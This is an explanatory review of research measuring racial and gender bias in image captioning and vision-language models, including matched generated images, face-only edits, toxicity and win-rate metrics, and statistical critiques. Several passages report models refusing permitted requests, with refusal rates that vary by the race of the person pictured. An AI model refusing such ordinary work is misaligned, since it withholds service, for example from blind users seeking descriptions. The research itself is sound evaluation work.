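A caption can also leave out the person. VinVL left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the margin of error was 1.6 points. In the human captions, the gap was close to zero.

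To measure demeaning language, the researchers searched the captions for four known problems: calling women "girls", calling Black men "boys", calling Black people animals, and mentioning nonexistent weapons in pictures of Black people. They found 27 cases in VinVL's captions and 178 in the human ones, most of them involving "girl". There are five human captions for every one of VinVL's, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that VinVL's captions are less demeaning.

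In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier definitions of representational harms, including those of Katzman and colleagues, are too general to measure well. They separate what a system writes from the effect it has on the world. By their definition, a stereotype presents members of a group as alike and different from others, and presents those with a certain trait as more typical of the group. A stereotype can be flattering, so "pretty" could qualify.

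The definition fits statements about whole groups better than captions, which usually describe one person. The caption "A woman cooking" is not a stereotype if the woman in the image is cooking. The stereotype may appear only across thousands of captions, if a model mentions cooking when women are doing it and omits it when men are. But the distinction between output and effect is useful, because none of the measures above tests whether a caption affects anyone.

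### Which errors people find harmful

*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, a 2024 survey-based paper on photo search, is the closest Wang and colleagues come to testing this. It studied searches that wrongly found objects in pictures, not errors in sentences, so applying its results to captions takes some guesswork.

The researchers first asked 80 people which of COCO's 80 object types Americans associate with men or women. Only 13 types were called stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them, including handbags for women (21 of 23 people) and trucks for men (14 of 18). Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier computer vision research had treated a link between men and keyboards as a stereotype. The groups were small, however, and ovens had a majority of only one vote (12 of 23).

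This is a problem for the captioning study, which assumed that words strongly correlated with a group were more likely to reflect stereotypes. A model may well mention keyboards more often for men without anyone seeing a stereotype in it.

The researchers then showed 600 people a page of photo search results with one of three kinds of error. A search for "oven" wrongly returned pictures of women, which reinforces a stereotype, or of men, which violates it. In the neutral version, a search for "bowl" wrongly returned pictures of women. They ran similar tests with other objects. Afterward, participants answered questions about their beliefs and feelings about women, and tagged and captioned some pictures. The researchers found no significant effect on any of these. But each participant saw only one page of results, so the study can't rule out an effect from years of seeing similar errors.

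In two further surveys, 100 and 300 people rated from 0 to 9 how harmful they personally found different errors. The table shows the average differences in points. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.62* | 1.06* | 0.18 |
| First survey: reinforcing minus violating | 0.28 | 0.73* | −0.16 |
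| Second survey: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.50* | 0.67* | 0.33* |
| Second survey: reinforcing minus violating | −0.04 | 0.25* | −0.34* |

Women consistently rated errors that reinforced stereotypes as more harmful than other errors. The last row appears to show no overall effect only because women and men disagreed. An auditor who used the average rating to decide which errors matter would miss this.

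The men's result came mainly from things people wear. For example, men were more bothered when a search wrongly found lipstick on a man than on a woman. For objects people don't wear, such as trucks and wine glasses, they rated the two errors about the same. This finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the first results, and only 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects were wearable.

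Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was under threat, or may have been reacting with hostility toward transgender people. In that case, they argue, developers should give the men's ratings less weight. The survey didn't test either explanation, and a man might object to the lipstick because he expects others to laugh at him. Even if one of these explanations is right, a company can't tell from ratings of harm whose discomfort it should try to reduce.

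## Matched and generated photographs shown to chat models

Zhao and colleagues had to search thousands of COCO photographs for pairs with similar scenes, and the people in those pairs could still differ in clothing, expression and gender. Image generators let researchers make matched pictures instead, for example by asking for a picture of someone cooking dinner and then for the same scene with a Black woman, a white man and so on. Chat models also answer questions about a picture or write stories about it, so auditors can test more than captions.

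### Four versions of each scene

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to build PAIRS, a set of 200 images showing 50 scenes in four versions each (a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman). They generated one picture of each scene, then used Midjourney's variation command to change the person until they had four similar images. They checked the results by eye and accepted small differences in the background.

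The scenes are deliberately ambiguous. In 20 of them, the clothes and setting fit two jobs, one done mostly by men and the other mostly by women. A person in scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse. Another 20 show everyday activities such as riding the bus. The last ten could show either a crime or something innocent, such as a person in a ski mask who might be a robber or a skier.

The four models tested (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) were open research models. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4's image input, and Google did not offer its Bard chatbot in Canada, where the researchers worked.

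For the job scenes, each model was asked to choose one of the two occupations. The male-dominated job scored 1, the female-dominated job −1, and a refusal or any other answer 0. Suppose that, in 120 answers about men, a model chooses the male-dominated job 70 times and the female-dominated one 40 times, and refuses 10 times. Its score for men is (70 − 40)/120 = 0.25. This score doesn't show bias by itself, because the clothes might make one job more likely, but an unbiased model would have the same score for women.

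All four models scored significantly higher for men. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. Three models rated white people higher on questions about social status, such as whether someone was wealthy or poor, but the difference was significant for only two models. None showed a significant racial difference in choosing between the criminal and innocent explanations. That is weak evidence of fairness, because there were only 20 pictures of each race, and asking about each picture three times doesn't enlarge the sample.

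Fraser and Kiritchenko also asked for descriptions and stories about the ten possible crime scenes. To find words typical of one group, they used a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in its basic form is

PMI = log₂ [P(word | group) / P(word)]

If "prisoner" makes up 0.4% of the words about the Black man in a scene and 0.1% of the words about all four people, its PMI for him is log₂ 4, or 2.

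When shown a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison especially often for the Black man, three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. The gap between men and women was at least as large as the racial gap. In two other scenes, when the person was Black, mPLUG-Owl mentioned guns that weren't in the picture. But in the ski mask scene, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

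Each model wrote only 18 texts about each picture (six prompts, three times each), so a single story can affect the results. LLaVA's typical words for the women in jumpsuits include "jasmine" and "olivia", presumably names it gave them.

### Scaling up to 171,000 images

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process with another generator, Stable Diffusion. Changing one word in a caption normally changes much of the picture. To limit this, they reused the generator's attention maps, which link each word to parts of the image, so that the unchanged words would affect the same areas in every version.

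Captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" cover 260 occupations. Some image sets show each scene in 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders. The others combine gender or race with five physical descriptions: skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed.

The team generated 5.4 million images and used automatic filters to remove sexual content and images that didn't match their captions. Another filter removed sets in which CLIP too often failed to recognize the intended race, gender or physical description. This left 170,832 images in 13,824 sets, or about 4% of the original sets. In a sample of the race and gender sets, 97.5% of the filtered images matched their captions. But filtering with CLIP probably favors images of people who look typical of their group, so the results may not apply as well to people who don't.

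Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, then showed the images to five open models and one commercial model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o saw only about 26,000 of them because of the cost. The open models alone wrote more than 57 million responses, too many to read, so the researchers used Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. For each set they calculated

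MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

The table shows the average for GPT-4o and two of the open models. One prompt asked for a detailed description of the image, and the other for five keywords describing the person's characteristics.

| Model | Race and gender: description | Race and gender: keywords | Physical type and gender: description | Physical type and gender: keywords |
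|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The differences were small when the models only described the picture, but for the open models they were much larger when the prompt invited a judgment of the person. GPT-4o's scores were low partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had a related problem when they developed *VLBiasBench*, which tests 15 open models and two commercial ones on generated images. When they asked for a story about a picture, most models just described it, which made bias hard to assess, so they instead told models to use the person's "racial information" and preferably to show some emotion. That prompt may reveal stereotypes that a plain request would not, but the responses are a poor guide to the alt text a user would get.

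MaxToxicity also depends on the size of the set. If every response had a 1% chance of being toxic, whoever was in the picture, the chance of at least one toxic response would be about 10% in a set of ten images and 26% in a set of 30. The sets that combine race and physical type have 30 images, so their high scores may partly reflect their size.

A better test is which groups received the most toxic response. In the race and gender sets with the largest differences, the open models' most toxic response was about a Black person 40–50% of the time. Chance would give about 17%, since Black men and Black women are two of the 12 groups. The most toxic response was about an obese person 60–80% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

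Some of the racial gap may come from Perspective. In small samples, its ratings agreed less with human ratings when the text mentioned that someone was Black. For example, it flagged a description of a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster, which the human reviewers considered harmless.

The researchers also tested the open models on real photographs and reported that all five produced the most toxic content for Black people. Their figures for the keyword prompt don't quite support this, because LLaVA-13b's score was 0.11 for both Black and Asian people.

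The researchers then used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words typical of each group and had GPT-4o pick out the stereotypes. In a manual check, about 82% of its choices were correct. GPT-4o's own words for Black men included "basketball", "hip-hop" and "gang-related". The race and gender images it was given covered eight occupations, including dancer, which could explain "hip-hop", but none involved basketball.

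### Marked words in VisBias

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, tested more commercial models but used photographs from Google Images instead of matched pictures. They collected 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations (basketball player, nurse, firefighter, chief executive, cook, doctor and lawyer). Each model described every photograph 16 times. The commercial models were GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe the companies' current models.

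The researchers looked for "marked words". In linguistics, an unmarked category is one that people treat as the default and often don't mention, as when they take "a doctor" to mean a man. The method finds words whose frequency differs by a statistically significant amount between descriptions of one group and descriptions of the default group. Huang and colleagues define white and male as the defaults, although their results also list typical words for white people and men. The table gives some of the words.

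| Group | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | makeup, blouse, hijab | hair, styled, blouse | ponytail, long, young |
| Men | tie, suit, beard | tie, suit, beard | tie, NBA, doctor |
| Asian | Asian, desk, laptop, gavel | desk, laptop, statue, gavel | Asian, desk, laptop, pastries |
| Black | African, braids, peppers | braids, tattoos, burger | African-American, peppers, Embiid |
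| Hispanic | bakery, books, engine | bakery, books, truck | Hispanic, Booker, bread |
| Middle Eastern | hijab, religious, modesty | hijab, headscarf, cultural | hijab, unwavering, danger |
| White | gown, pasta, seafood | wig, barrister, pasta | blond, pasta, Nowitzki |

Many of these words probably reflect the photographs more than the models. Joel Embiid and Dirk Nowitzki are basketball players, so a single picture could have put each name on the list. GPT-4o's words for Asian people include "statue", "lady", "justice" and "gavel", which suggests that one or more of the Asian lawyers posed with a statue of Lady Justice. All three models associated desks and laptops with Asian people, which could result from a shared stereotype or from the pictures, which were the same for all three.

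Describing each photograph 16 times makes chance differences between the photographs look more significant than they are. Suppose two of the 140 photographs of Asian people show a statue, none of the 140 of white people do, and the models always mention it. The word "statue" then appears in 32 descriptions of Asian people and none of white people. If the 32 descriptions were independent, the chance of all of them falling in one group would be about one in two billion. But they come from only two photographs, and the chance of both falling in the same group is about 50%. The test needs to treat all the descriptions of a photograph as one observation.

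Some of the words are better evidence about the models. "Doctor" was typical of Gemini's descriptions of men, even though the photographs show equal numbers of male and female doctors. The number of doctors therefore can't explain the difference, though the women might have worn white coats less often. Neither "doctor" nor "nurse" is among the leading words for either gender in descriptions by GPT-4V or GPT-4o.

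Racial labels are even harder to attribute to objects in the pictures. GPT-4V and Gemini used "Asian" and words for African descent as markers, but none of the three models had "white" among its leading words for white people. Fraser and Kiritchenko found the same pattern in PAIRS, where the models often called people Black or African-American but didn't call anyone white or Caucasian. The two studies used different models and pictures, so this is one of the more reliable findings.

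The word "hijab" may be accurate. If Google's image search tends to return women in headscarves for "Middle Eastern", the descriptions will mention headscarves. But "modesty" and "religious" interpret the clothing.

The sentiment scores show no consistent gender bias. GPT-4V and Gemini described women slightly more positively than men, and GPT-4o did the opposite. Gemini's descriptions of Black people were the most positive and least negative of any racial group, although Huang and colleagues name Black and Middle Eastern people as the main targets of bias in its descriptions. The descriptions of Black people also contained the most stereotype words, but each group had its own word list, so the totals aren't comparable.

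### How objects and backgrounds change the scores

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a person's gender can be predicted from the rest of a photograph, using four collections of real photographs with gender labels. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted gender correctly 71–81% of the time, and one given only the background did so 58–66% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

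Objects and backgrounds are confounds. For example, if more of the women than the men were photographed in classrooms, a model might label more women as potentially good teachers even if gender did not affect its output.

The researchers asked six open models questions about personality, skills and occupations, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. They subtracted the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men to get the gap, then altered the photographs and asked again. The alterations hardly affected whether people could recognize the person's gender. The table shows some of the larger changes, with the gaps in percentage points.

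| Model and photographs | Alteration | Gap before | Gap after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO | Background slightly blurred | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO | Background slightly blurred | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects blacked out | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |

The relative changes look large because the original gaps were small. None moved by as much as two percentage points. The paper also reports that Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on the FACET photographs to the second most biased when objects were blacked out. But its original gap was only 0.07 points smaller than the third-place model's, so the original ranking meant little.

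Hirota and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly measure how models respond to things other than gender. The evidence shows that the scores are unstable, but not that the original gaps were spurious. In the first two rows, blurring the background widened the gap, so the background may have been hiding a response to the person. Changing the brightness usually moved the gaps by less than 10%, which suggests that random variation isn't the main explanation. However, a small change in brightness alters a picture much less than blurring the whole background.

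They recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it shifts when the pictures change, and suggest combining the two:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × shift)

The value of α determines how much instability counts. The paper describes a model with a gap of 0.05 and a shift of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. With the shifts written as fractions, the formula produces this ranking only if α is greater than 2. At α = 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model looks better.

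The study didn't test commercial models or free descriptions. But the VisBias photographs have the same weakness, and a description is even more likely to depend on the objects in a picture, since describing a picture includes mentioning them.

In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated 18,360 images of people in white, red or blue clothing, with six races and two genders in each color. They asked eight open models to "Describe this person objectively" and scored the answers for sentiment, warmth and competence. The scores varied with color as well as with race and gender. If a generator changes the color of someone's shirt along with their race in a matched pair of pictures, the color could account for some of the difference between the descriptions.

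The effect of color may be very small, however. Each comparison of two colors has 6,120 pairs of images, enough for an average difference of about a fortieth of a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

### What the image generator adds

Image generators also add their own stereotypes. When Howard and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a "football player", it produced images of American football for white, Black and Latino people and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. A chat model that mentioned a helmet for one man and a soccer ball for another would describe the pictures correctly, but an auditor could count this as racial bias.

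In other cases, the generator changed the wrong person, sometimes giving the requested race to a barber's client instead of the barber. A filter that only checks whether CLIP recognizes an Asian person in the picture could easily miss this. In a sample of images, the generator also failed to draw any male midwives or maids. If a filter removes such failures, the strongest stereotypes may be missing from the test.

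The starting picture can matter too. Choi and colleagues began every scene with a picture of an Asian man in white clothes and edited it to show everyone else. As in *Gender Slopes*, some groups therefore needed bigger edits than others, which may have left more flaws in their pictures.

Some critics object to the idea of changing only someone's race or gender, because neither can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Howard and colleagues reply that they are changing an image, not a human being. That answers the objection for the experiment, but what a "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" person looks like in the images still depends on the generator, and the audit measures how models respond to that version of the group. Editing only the face in a real photograph leaves less of the image to the generator.

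## Face-only edits and refusals in tests of commercial chat models

In January 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues published *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They edited only the faces in 48 real photographs and asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the people's income, education and approachability.

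### Ten faces in each photograph

The researchers chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image then made ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five races (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and white) and two genders. The researchers call the resulting set of 480 images FOCUS. The editing instructions differed only in the group they named. The model had to keep the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age, but could change the hair and accessories where the new face required it.

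"Face-only" is an approximation, because versions of the same photograph also differed outside the face area, by 0.022 on average on the paper's pixel measure, compared with 0.141 inside it. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample of the images, which shows that a model can recognize the edits but not that people would find the faces natural. About 12% of the versions had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. Excluding them hardly changed the results for approachability, where a smile seems most likely to matter.

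Half the images also put a man's face on a woman's body, or the reverse. To see whether this mismatch caused the results, Chen and colleagues analyzed the two halves separately. On a question about salary, men led by 11% where face and body matched and by 15% where they didn't. Neither half holds clothing constant, because the matched half compares photographs of men with photographs of women, and the mismatched half swaps their bodies. But if clothing explained the results, men would lead in one half and women in the other.

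The results held up less well when the researchers re-edited 12 of the photographs with a second image editor, from OpenAI, and tested whether gaps in individual occupations kept the same direction. GPT-5's gender gaps in salary always did, but its race gaps did so only half the time, as would be expected by chance. Gemini showed the reverse pattern. The test was small, with two photographs per occupation, but it is a reason to distrust any result for a single occupation.

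### Choosing between two faces

In the first task, the model was given two versions of one photograph and had to pick one. The task asked three questions: who appeared likely to have the higher income, who appeared more educated, and whom the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions (which the paper calls "perceived safety"). Each photograph had ten versions, which made 45 pairs per photograph and 2,160 pairs per question.

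The prompt instructed the model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgments were stereotypes. A model that followed this instruction and accurately reproduced common stereotypes would therefore look very biased.

Models sometimes favor whichever picture comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders. They kept the comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. From these they calculated

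win rate of a group = kept comparisons in which the model chose someone from the group / kept comparisons that included someone from the group

Suppose the Black woman's version of a photograph is compared with the other nine, and the model refuses two of the comparisons and chooses her in one of the remaining seven. Her win rate is 1/7, or 14%. The formula can mislead for larger groups. A comparison between two men always counts as a win for men, so a model with no preference would give men a win rate of 64%. The paper's gender charts avoid this by using only pairs of a man and a woman of the same race.

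GPT-5 and Gemini both tended to choose men for income and education and women for safety. On income, Black women lost nearly every comparison against many of the other groups, while white men often won. The two models' win rates for the 45 pairings had a correlation of 0.87 on income, 0.74 on education and 0.70 on safety. In a repeat of the income test with one model, which the paper doesn't name, the gender win rate was 98.6%, presumably for men.

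That figure can be high even when the model's estimates for men and women differ slightly. If the model estimated $101,000 for every man and $100,000 for every woman, the man would get the higher estimate in 100% of comparisons, though the gap would be 1%.

### Judging one face at a time

In the second task, the model was shown one photograph and asked to choose one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education. Both models put men in higher salary brackets than women. GPT-5 had the largest gender gap of the models compared, and Gemini had one of the smaller ones. Most nonwhite groups got lower brackets than white people.

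GPT-5 tended to choose the man as more educated when shown a pair, but gave women higher education levels when shown one person at a time. The prompts may explain this, since GPT-5 was asked for society's stereotypes when shown pairs and about the person in the picture when shown individuals. The answer scale could also matter. If GPT-5 gave every doctor a doctorate, the average gap between men and women would depend entirely on photographs where the education level was less clear.

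Whether a question is about income or safety changes which gender the model favors, because the common stereotype "men earn more" favors men and "women are less threatening" favors women. A single score for bias toward men would hide these opposite effects by averaging them.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on the uncontrolled VisBias photographs. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a group's answers have the same distribution as everyone's. On the paper's scale, the salary figure for Middle Eastern people was 2.1 on FOCUS and 25.8 on VisBias. For Black people it was 3.9 on FOCUS and 19.4 on VisBias. Clothes and settings probably account for much of the difference. But every group in FOCUS appears in the same 48 photographs, while each group in VisBias has its own, so chance differences between photographs also raise the VisBias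 figures. The education results were mixed, and the figure for Black people was higher on FOCUS.

### Recommending a salary

In the third task, the model played a hiring manager. It received an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and had to recommend a salary in dollars. The researchers combined 50 biographies with all 80 portraits in each occupation, for 24,000 requests per model. The table gives the p-values for differences by race and gender. Values below .05 are conventionally significant.

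| Occupation | GPT-5: race | GPT-5: gender | Gemini: race | Gemini: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | .133 | .251 | .478 | .075 |
| Cook | .474 | .698 | <.001 | .007 |
| Doctor | .039 | .163 | .942 | .286 |
| Lawyer | .867 | .219 | .808 | .013 |
| Nurse | .167 | .661 | .008 | .988 |
| Teacher | .083 | .601 | .020 | .123 |
| All six | .055 | .349 | .470 | .082 |

The paper concludes that disparities persist when only the face changes. This task offers little support for that conclusion for GPT-5, since only one of its 12 single-occupation results is significant, about what chance would produce. The evidence for Gemini is better, with five of 12 results significant.

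The paper also reports the largest gaps for chief executives, but neither of these models has a significant result for that occupation. A few extreme answers could produce a gap that is large but not significant. Each race has 800 recommendations per occupation, so a single answer of $10 million among 799 of $200,000 would raise that group's average by 6%.

### From judgments to captions

These tasks show that a face can affect a judgment the model has to make, but none of them involves writing a description, and few captions need to mention salary. When asked for alt text, GPT-5 might write the same sentence for all ten versions of a lawyer, or it might call some "confident" and others "friendly". It seems to have the associations that could produce such differences, at least when a prompt asks for stereotypes, but the study doesn't test whether they appear unprompted.

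When the researchers asked the models for a brief reason with each single-photograph answer, 57% of the reasons about salary and 65% of those about education cited context rather than the face. The context was nearly identical in all ten versions, so those reasons can't explain why the answers differed.

FOCUS would be well suited to testing captions directly. An auditor could request alt text for all 480 images and compare the ten descriptions of each photograph, treating the photograph as the unit of analysis.

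### The comparisons that went missing

The researchers report discarding 1,246 of 6,480 paired comparisons, or 19.2%. The discard rate was 9.4% for education, 13.4% for income and 35.0% for safety. Refusals made up 87% of the discards. In the rest, the model chose a different person when the order changed.

Dropping the inconsistent answers makes preferences look stronger, because a model is most likely to switch answers when it has no real preference. But inconsistent answers made up only about 2% of comparisons, so the effect must be small.

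Refusals could matter much more. Suppose a model chooses the woman in 80% of the safety comparisons it answers, and refuses or contradicts itself in 35% of all safety comparisons. Women's share of all the comparisons would be 52% (0.80 × 0.65) if the missing answers had all favored men, and 87% if they had all favored women. For income, where 13.4% of answers are missing, the same calculation gives a range of 69% to 83%.

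These extremes are unlikely, but the refusals weren't random. On the safety question, the share of comparisons kept varied by about 11 percentage points between races. If a model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have picked the white person, the remaining comparisons understate its bias.

### Refusals on earlier tests

Refusals affect many other tests of this kind. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models refused 300 prompts from each of four tests, based on a manual check. One of these tests was PAIRS, the set of generated scenes with matched people. The table shows the percentage of refusals for two commercial models and two open ones.

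| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-Bench | 83 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 61 | 63 |
| VLA-Gender | 97 | 98 | 86 | 71 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 41 | 61 |

They counted any answer that was useless for comparing groups, including "unsure", so the figures overstate how often the models declined to engage. They treated these answers as missing data, but "unsure" can also be the best answer. SB-Bench shows people and asks questions that a photograph can't answer, such as who is more intelligent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepBias*, count abstaining as correct on such questions and report an accuracy of 95.8% for the newer GPT-5.5 on SB-Bench.

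An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Testers show a model images of 100 men and 100 women in scrubs and ask whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. For the men, it answers "doctor" 30 times and "nurse" 10 times, and refuses 60 times. For the women, it gives each answer 10 times and refuses 80 times.

| Treatment of refusals | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 (doctor 1, nurse −1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
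| Leave out | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Count as correct | 60% | 80% | 20 points, in women's favor |

Fraser and Kiritchenko used the first method for PAIRS, Chen and colleagues used the second, and Li and colleagues used the third. The safest course is to publish each group's refusal rate next to the bias score.

Refusal rates can differ considerably by the race of the person pictured. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models about pictures of people from five racial groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, almost never refused. Each group had only ten generated images, so a few pictures could have strongly affected the rates, but the gaps also appeared with ten real photographs per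 group.

Whether a refusal harms anyone depends on the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested text models with harmful prompts about different groups and found that, among religious groups, the models refused most often when the prompts were about Jews and Muslims. Those refusals protect the groups, but refusing to tell a blind user who is in a photograph withholds a service.

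A refusal count may also change when the same requests are repeated. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each request to alter a photograph five times. Gemini was fairly consistent, but GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request.

### Attaching the photograph as the user's own

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by asking about something other than the person in the picture. Their prompts begin "I've attached my photo" and go on to one of three tasks:

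- **Story:** write a short story about an imaginary person, stating the character's job, education, personality and so on.
- **Explanation:** explain a term such as "eigenvalue" or "fugue".
- **Exam:** answer a college-level multiple-choice question.

The photographs come from FairFace, a collection of face pictures labeled by gender and race. The researchers argue that an unbiased model should give everyone equally technical explanations and similar characters, because the pictures don't show what users know or like. They make an exception for the character's gender, which may match the user's. None of the models they checked refused any of these prompts.

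They score the results with total variation distance, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another. Here the comparison is with an equal split between groups:

TVD = ½ × Σ |observed share − equal share|

For k groups, the researchers divide the total variation distance (TVD) from an equal split by its maximum, 1 − 1/k, and multiply by 100, so scores run from 0 to 100. Suppose 40 stories have a nurse as the main character, 30 written for women and 10 for men. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.5 each in an equal split, so TVD is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Dividing by the maximum of 0.5 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 50. In the story task, the researchers calculate a score for every job, personality trait and other attribute, and average the scores.

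| Model | Story: gender | Story: race | Explanation: gender | Explanation: race | Exam: gender | Exam: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Open models, average | 34.6 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The researchers tested 16 open models from several developers but left three out of the exam scores because their answers were close to random. Commercial models did better than open ones on stories and exams. On explanations, they had little advantage, and GPT-4o's gender score was worse than the open average. In GPT-4o's stories, mechanics appeared more often for men and nurses more often for women.

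A score above 0 doesn't necessarily indicate bias. If ten stories feature a baker and the model ignores the photograph, chance alone will still produce a score of about 25 on average. With 100 such stories, it would be about 8. A model that invents more varied characters writes fewer stories about each type, so it will have a higher score by chance unless the average excludes rare answers.

The paper also mentions that men received the harder explanation 90% of the time in computer science. This figure can't be the average for the subject, because a 90–10 split would score 80, and no model scored above 18 for gender in computer science. The figure may describe a single term.

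### Is this the same as biased description?

The user-photo method measures whether a model treats people differently according to how they look, not how it describes them. A model that ignored the attached photograph would score close to 0 but could still mention women's looks and men's jobs when asked for alt text.

The story scores may not depend much on how the model interprets a face. If the model gives a female user a female character, and its female characters are more often nurses, the jobs will differ by user because of an association between words. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would remove this effect, but leaving the character's gender out of the scoring doesn't. Hirota and colleagues told a text-only model the user's gender with phrases such as "I'm a woman". Its gender score was 21.4, compared with 27.3 for a similar model that received photographs,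 so much of the effect can occur without any image.

Scores on the three tasks were also nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. Since a model's story scores barely predict its explanation scores, they are unlikely to predict much about its captions.

Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that plain requests for a description also avoid refusals, but they reject such requests because objects and backgrounds affect the answers. This is the same problem of incidental features, and face-only edits largely solve it. Using the FOCUS images with a plain captioning prompt would avoid both this problem and refusals, but neither team did so.

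### Tests of newer models

In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested several of the newer models that have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using generated pictures of people who differed in age, race or gender. In one question, the person has been stopped by police outside a supermarket, and the model must answer whether he committed a crime. The choices are yes, no and "cannot determine", and only the last counts as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on an initial set of questions and on a harder set designed to expose biases in five open models.

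| Model | Initial questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 91.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.9 | 79.0 |

Li and colleagues call every wrong answer biased, but their score doesn't compare groups. A model that answered "no" for everyone would score 0% while treating everyone alike. GPT-5.5 answered 9% of the harder questions wrong, and those errors could be spread evenly across groups or fall mostly on one. Each question comes with two or three matched pictures, so the researchers could check this by counting how often a model's answer changes with the person pictured.

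The high scores also come from questions that let a model abstain. A request for alt text has no "cannot determine" option, and the model has to choose which details to mention.

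## Tracing inconsistent descriptions to their source

An audit can show that a service describes men and women differently without showing why. The remedy depends on the cause. One company might need new training photographs, another might need new labels, and a third might only need to lower its confidence threshold. Researchers can't inspect a commercial service's training data or settings, but they can examine public image collections and open models, whose weights anyone can download.

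### Six possible sources

In their 2020 study of gendered backgrounds, Barlas and colleagues mapped where bias can enter a commercial service. The internal sources are the training data, the model, and any rules the company adds to make its output fairer. External sources include laws that force a company to change its results and customers who misread them. The table divides the internal sources further. Each row gives a pattern that an audit might find and another possible cause of it.

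| Possible source | What an audit might find | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the training images | More errors for one group in every setting | A stricter confidence threshold for words about that group |
| What people appear with | Errors that change with the setting or clothes | Annotators who guessed from the setting |
| How annotators describe people | More words about looks or race for some groups, even in identical portraits | A vocabulary with more such words for those groups |
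| Which tags the provider allows | A word that never appears for anyone | A threshold so high that the word never passes |
| How the provider sets thresholds | Missing tags more often than wrong ones | A limit on tags per picture, or too few training images |
| Later training or policy | Refusals, neutral wording, or a sudden change between two dates | New training images or a new vocabulary |

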